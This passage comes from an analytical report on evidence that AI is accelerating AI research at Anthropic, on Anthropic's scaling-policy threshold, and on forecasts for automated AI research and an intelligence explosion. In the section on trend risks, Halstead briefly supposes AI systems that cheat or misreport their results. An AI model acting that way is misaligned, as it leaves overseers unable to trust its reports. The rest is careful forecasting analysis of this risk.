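The last row uses the share that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's research spending, so that share isn't an extreme choice. The speed-ups of 1.4 and 3 are both within the range that METR wouldn't find surprising.

The third step is the hardest to determine. Suppose that algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, that research effort has to triple as well to sustain this, and that AI makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. At the start, this takes about six times the labour. If the faster pace lasts six months, efficiency grows nearly fourfold instead of 1.7-fold, and the company has used up so many more ideas that it needs over 30 times the labour to maintain that pace. If the faster pace has lasted only two months, it needs about 11 times. So Cotra's tenfold figure fits a 2.5-fold speedup only if most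 of AI's effect is very recent, or if ideas are running out more slowly than assumed here.

She notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal polls in October, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure, for Mythos Preview, had already drawn criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what staff were asked and how long they spent answering.

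Kwa (2026) calculated from code output that the gain was more than twofold, which is a lower limit. The estimate assumes that the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, and others at METR disagree with the estimate. It is compatible with a tenfold uplift in October, but also with a much smaller one.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as each researcher getting a team of ten, because ten people don't produce ten times as much valuable work. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

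If she is right about labour, the finding is also evidence about whether a shortage of chips would hold research back. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, one of the values considered earlier, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, not enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the speed-up rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, or that some of the best algorithms work only at scales that need more chips.

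### Could something else have caused it?

Faster growth in training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation, and METR is confident it can rule this out. The possibility of a single unusually good model is harder to rule out. Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored far above earlier Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one big jump and then continued at its old pace.

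The unreleased models in METR's data count against that story because they continue the steeper trend. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR could date these models by the day most employees got access to them. But dprkay points out that two of them share dates with public models, and thinks they are other versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

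dprkay also had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for staff to learn to use Mythos Preview made it 1.69. So part of the measured acceleration may be a one-time gain, but a substantial increase in pace remains. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise that happens to match what people expected.

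New training methods are a more serious rival explanation. Epoch AI had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke this trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up this way until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled.

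If AI help had doubled the pace of progress on top of the doubling from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, but they aren't. Each company has sped up once, at a different time, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't just the same reasoning breakthrough a year later.

This explanation accounts for when the pace increased and why it stayed high, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR also claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which the public evidence can't confirm. OpenAI has had its reasoning models for two years and now uses agents heavily, so a second acceleration there would be good evidence that AI is the cause. So would continued acceleration at Anthropic, because a single change of method should increase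 the pace once, not repeatedly.

Combining data from several companies can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following one company.

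Benchmarks could mislead in either direction. If Anthropic trained its newer models more heavily on the kinds of task in the index, scores would rise faster than general ability. On some of the benchmarks, models already answer nearly everything correctly, which makes further progress hard to see. An index can also miss what matters for research. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement for internal use, yet the model scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the score is too low because Anthropic hadn't bothered to give a model for internal use a full range of general skills.

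Hiring is another possible cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Adding staff at the usual rate wouldn't make progress accelerate, but a burst of unusually good hires might.

The acceleration is still somewhat worrying even if AI didn't cause it. Davidson points out that if progress has sped up without much more research labour, each unit of research must be producing more progress than people thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. Someone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of either AI's contribution to research or the progress each unit of research produces. Davidson still thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is far from overwhelming and "could go either way".

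### Discoveries in public

If AI is speeding up research, the effect might also show up outside AI companies. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered public records of discoveries in three fields for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) and looked for a change of pace around January 2026.

Discoveries of software vulnerabilities have risen sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Firefox's count rose from 210 to 342, and Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total. People credited AI with most of the extra discoveries in OpenSSL, but with only 11% of the 2026 total for Firefox and 1.3% for Microsoft. One database recorded only a 10% rise over six months in vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, while the number of known vulnerabilities rose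 by 45%. Many of the new discoveries may therefore not matter much, though attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw.

Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but Cunningham and Rush found it harder to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this doesn't measure their value. Cunningham and Rush also checked five well-known lists of open problems, counted three results that mathematicians had obtained with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence. Their count stops in August, so it leaves out later work such as the large set of AI-generated results that OpenAI published in October.

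They found no clear acceleration in the third field, making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest to what AI companies do. They followed seven long-running efforts. In one, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. AI contributed five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining around 50 rating points a year, almost entirely without AI. The latest annual release of Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, was only 0.6% faster than the last, compared with a 13% gain the year before.

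Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since other researchers had reported beating the best known results on optimisation problems using a simple AI model and very little money. They suggest that people may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, or that AI may be better at it. Secrecy could also explain the difference, since an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models, so people outside the company can't use it for this work as freely as its own staff can.

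The study therefore doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. It covers a different and slightly earlier period, and AI companies spend much more on their own research than hobbyists do on chess engines. But it weakens the case for a general speed-up in algorithmic research. The two results can both hold only if Anthropic's advantage comes from better private models, much more spending, or discoveries that it hasn't disclosed.

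### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic had committed itself in advance to watching for this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
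2. AI's part in the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed such risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and too coarse a choice of answers, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

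In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up was plausibly above two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

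METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position then changed within days. In early November, the prospectus for its share sale said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra argued from METR's findings that it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 9, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that on November 10 it amended its prospectus to say that the company *had* met it. Anthropic based the amended statement on "what we expect from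 future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Neither shows whether the pace of progress had doubled by then. METR's figure of 1.9 is close to two, but METR compares the recent pace with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. If progress was unusually slow during part of METR's baseline period, which METR considers possible, the speed-up would be smaller by the policy's standard.

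The second condition also leaves room for disagreement. On METR's figures, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Someone who thinks AI must supply the whole doubling would say Anthropic hadn't yet met the condition. Cotra's reading is more natural, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

The words "or expects" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without resolving either question. Its declaration is partly a forecast, and outsiders can't examine its basis because Anthropic redacted the forecasts it showed METR.

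## When do forecasters expect full automation of AI research?

Anthropic keeps its own forecasts secret, but many other forecasters publish theirs. In 2026, those forecasts ranged from the end of 2027 to about 2050. The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things.

### What the dates refer to

The writer Benjamin Todd gives the earliest date. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. OpenAI said in its September report on research acceleration that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extended the growth in METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for automated coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026)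 uses Thomas Kwa's deliberately cautious model of the whole research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest date, from a survey of AI experts.

| Forecaster | What would have happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
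| Chan and colleagues | AI completes half of the tasks that take a person several months | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) or mid-2030 (Lifland's) |
| METR | AI can do 99% of the work of AI research | 2032 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median expert, if it happens this century) |

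None of these dates is a forecast of when an intelligence explosion will happen. People may still have to choose the experiments after AI has automated coding. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model predicts superintelligence one year after automated coding. That gap grows to 1.75 years if the model uses Lifland's value for just one setting, how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, as Lifland explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project.

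In Kwa's model, AI could take over nearly all research without an explosion. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its 2026 level. But in most runs, software becomes only a thousand to ten million times more efficient, a range that includes the roughly two-million-fold gain from continuing at Kwa's estimated 2026 pace of fivefold a year. The extra research mostly goes into keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Kwa still calls the result transformative. The model leaves out superhuman skill at choosing experiments, which could make progress much faster.

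METR (2025) asked about acceleration directly in a small pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the old pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

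They then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely. The experts' median probability barely changed, to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The experts gave it better than even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then.

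The question stays open until the end of 2028. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which makes 8% look low. But that finding covers only one company and uses a different baseline.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the things it could measure had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Other forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred. The table adds forecasts by Todd, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose earlier survey appears in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

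| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Expert panel: best score on a hard coding benchmark, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
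| Expert panel: task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Todd: task length at 80% success for Mythos Preview | About 6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Greenblatt: speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic |

*AI 2027* predicted that most things would happen too early, while the panel predicted they would happen too late. The panel's worst miss is a little less significant than it looks, because the benchmark score was based on only 15 problems. But the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that experts also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

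Forecasters have also overestimated benchmark scores. Respondents to a 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped score predicted that the best model would reach 88% on SWE-bench by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. They predicted that AI companies would earn only about half of what they did. So the same person could have overestimated how well models would do on tests while underestimating how much customers would pay for those models.

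The most important prediction here is *AI 2027*'s forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February its authors scored this as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. By November the prediction looked on time or early. Cotra's calculation from METR's findings implies that AI was making algorithms at Anthropic improve two to three times as fast.

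If METR's figures are right, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%, two to five times the increase Greenblatt had forecast. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

He also describes events as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario's own August assessment put progress at only 70–90% of the predicted speed. He was judging by the acceleration of research, which METR measured in the autumn, while the assessment averaged many indicators. The least accurate prediction was for a survey measure of public attention to AI, which is little help in predicting when AI will automate research. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. The scenario's most important milestone, the superhuman coder, isn't due until March 2027.

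### Two years later, then back again

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates a good deal. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. His median was later because the explosion could come much later than 2027 but not much earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

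FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the original model, expected later dates than the authors did. It notes that they moved towards its view during 2025 and then "snapped back".

New data explains part of the April change. METR's time horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought a model would need to automate coding from three years to one, measured at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may well be right, but a forecast that moves this much because of one model could easily move again.

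### From a trend to a date

Todd's forecast starts from Anthropic's index, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in November 2027. Automation may instead follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The standard S-curve through the same figures reaches 99% in April 2027. Five months of data can't show which curve is right, or whether the last few percent will take years.

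Chan and colleagues' date is easier to check. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from about one working week in November 2026 to about 39 working weeks by mid-2028, well within their "months-long" range. But AI would complete tasks of that length only half the time. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success was only about a twelfth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio holds and a company needs 80% reliability, the date would be about a year later.

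In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on labour uplift in coding. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI automates coding. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automation of coding in spring 2028.

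The forecast date depends surprisingly little on the starting uplift. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo finds believable, the same formula gives spring 2030. If it was 10 by October, as Cotra estimates for research labour as a whole, the formula gives March 2027. An error in the doubling time could matter just as much, since doubling every ten months instead of five would also push the date from 2028 to 2030.

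The project's other two methods extrapolate time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method assumes that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views.

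Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model was too confident. He put the chance of automated coding by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%, and the chance by 2035 at 80%, compared with nearly 90%. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by a treaty or a voluntary slowdown would not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

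Kwa's 2032 forecast depends mostly on how much better AI has to get to take over more of the work. He measures this as the growth in effective compute needed to raise AI's share of research from 50% to 73%, and his guesses range from 4.5-fold to 67-fold. With software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take a little under three years if the 4.5-fold guess is right and over seven if the 67-fold guess is. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

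### The case for a much later date

The expert panel's median of 2050 seems to contradict this. The median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Most of these people do not dismiss AI, since the experts on average gave it a 70% chance of having at least as much impact as electricity by 2040.

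Part of the difference comes from the definition, which requires AI to outperform professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. AI research might be automated long before law, teaching and management, because AI companies have excellent data on their own work. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2030 and still answer 2050.

But to do so, they would have to believe that automated research wouldn't lead to an explosion, or that an explosion wouldn't soon produce AI capable of the remaining jobs. The panel's answer is therefore evidence against an early explosion as well as early automation. The panel's record on near-term questions about coding weakens this evidence, because what it forecast for the end of 2026 and 2030 had nearly or fully happened within weeks. Its members might still be right that doing whole jobs is much harder than passing tests.

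### What AI researchers said in interviews

People who build AI also disagree about this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI systems would speed up AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with those systems, and what governments should do.

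Field and colleagues don't report how many researchers expected an explosion. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. These groups overlap, so many of the researchers evidently considered an explosion doubtful but still worth worrying about.

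Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. University researchers more often expected major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. People at universities said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks or cost them funding.

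Each side had a plausible explanation for the other's mistake. Academics said that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and people at AI companies said that academics have heard decades of broken promises about AI.

The study can't show how common these views are, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. It is also more than a year old. One company researcher was planning on time horizons doubling every four months and thought a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which would put it in spring 2027. METR's estimates reached about that level in November 2026, a few months earlier than even this researcher, who expected rapid progress, had predicted.

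### Why a trend can mislead in either direction

Past trends in AI progress will continue only if their causes do. Kwa assumes that AI companies will double their staff every year until 2029 and then expand it by only 10% a year, and that growth in compute will slow too. If help from AI doesn't make up for this, progress will slow just when forecasters expect full automation. Lifland expects shortages of training data to cause some delay. Halstead suggests that trust could become the bottleneck. A company can't hand over a project to AI that cheats or misreports its results, however skilled it is, and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than skill.

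Trends can also accelerate. AI that speeds up research will speed up the trend, and a new training method can do the same, as reasoning models did in 2024. Many people also expect longer tasks to get easier for AI relative to shorter ones, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's spring post objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily run a large project for a year.

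Forecasts that use time horizons depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this assumption could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That sensitivity was a large part of the reason for building a model that doesn't use time horizons.

### Companies that forecast their own success

AI companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when people believe they are about to succeed. A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. Forecasting automated research helps companies with investors and with hiring. Companies also have some reason to be cautious, because the same forecast may alarm governments and encourage them to intervene.

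The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers who privately expect automation sooner than it does. It argues that if nobody inside the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then. This is sensible, but the researchers could be sincere and still be wrong, especially if they joined a company because they already believed in its plans.

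Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly what others call artificial general intelligence, by early 2027, which now looks too early. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance at about 6%, using a more precise definition. With only months left before that date, METR thought that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, but was probably right to doubt Anthropic's date.

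OpenAI has done better so far, since it announced on schedule that it had built its "research intern", but it set that goal itself and judged its own success. A target also differs from a forecast, because a company may aim for a date it expects to miss, and it can put more staff and chips into meeting the target. March 2028 will be a fair test only if people outside OpenAI can judge whether its system does a researcher's job.
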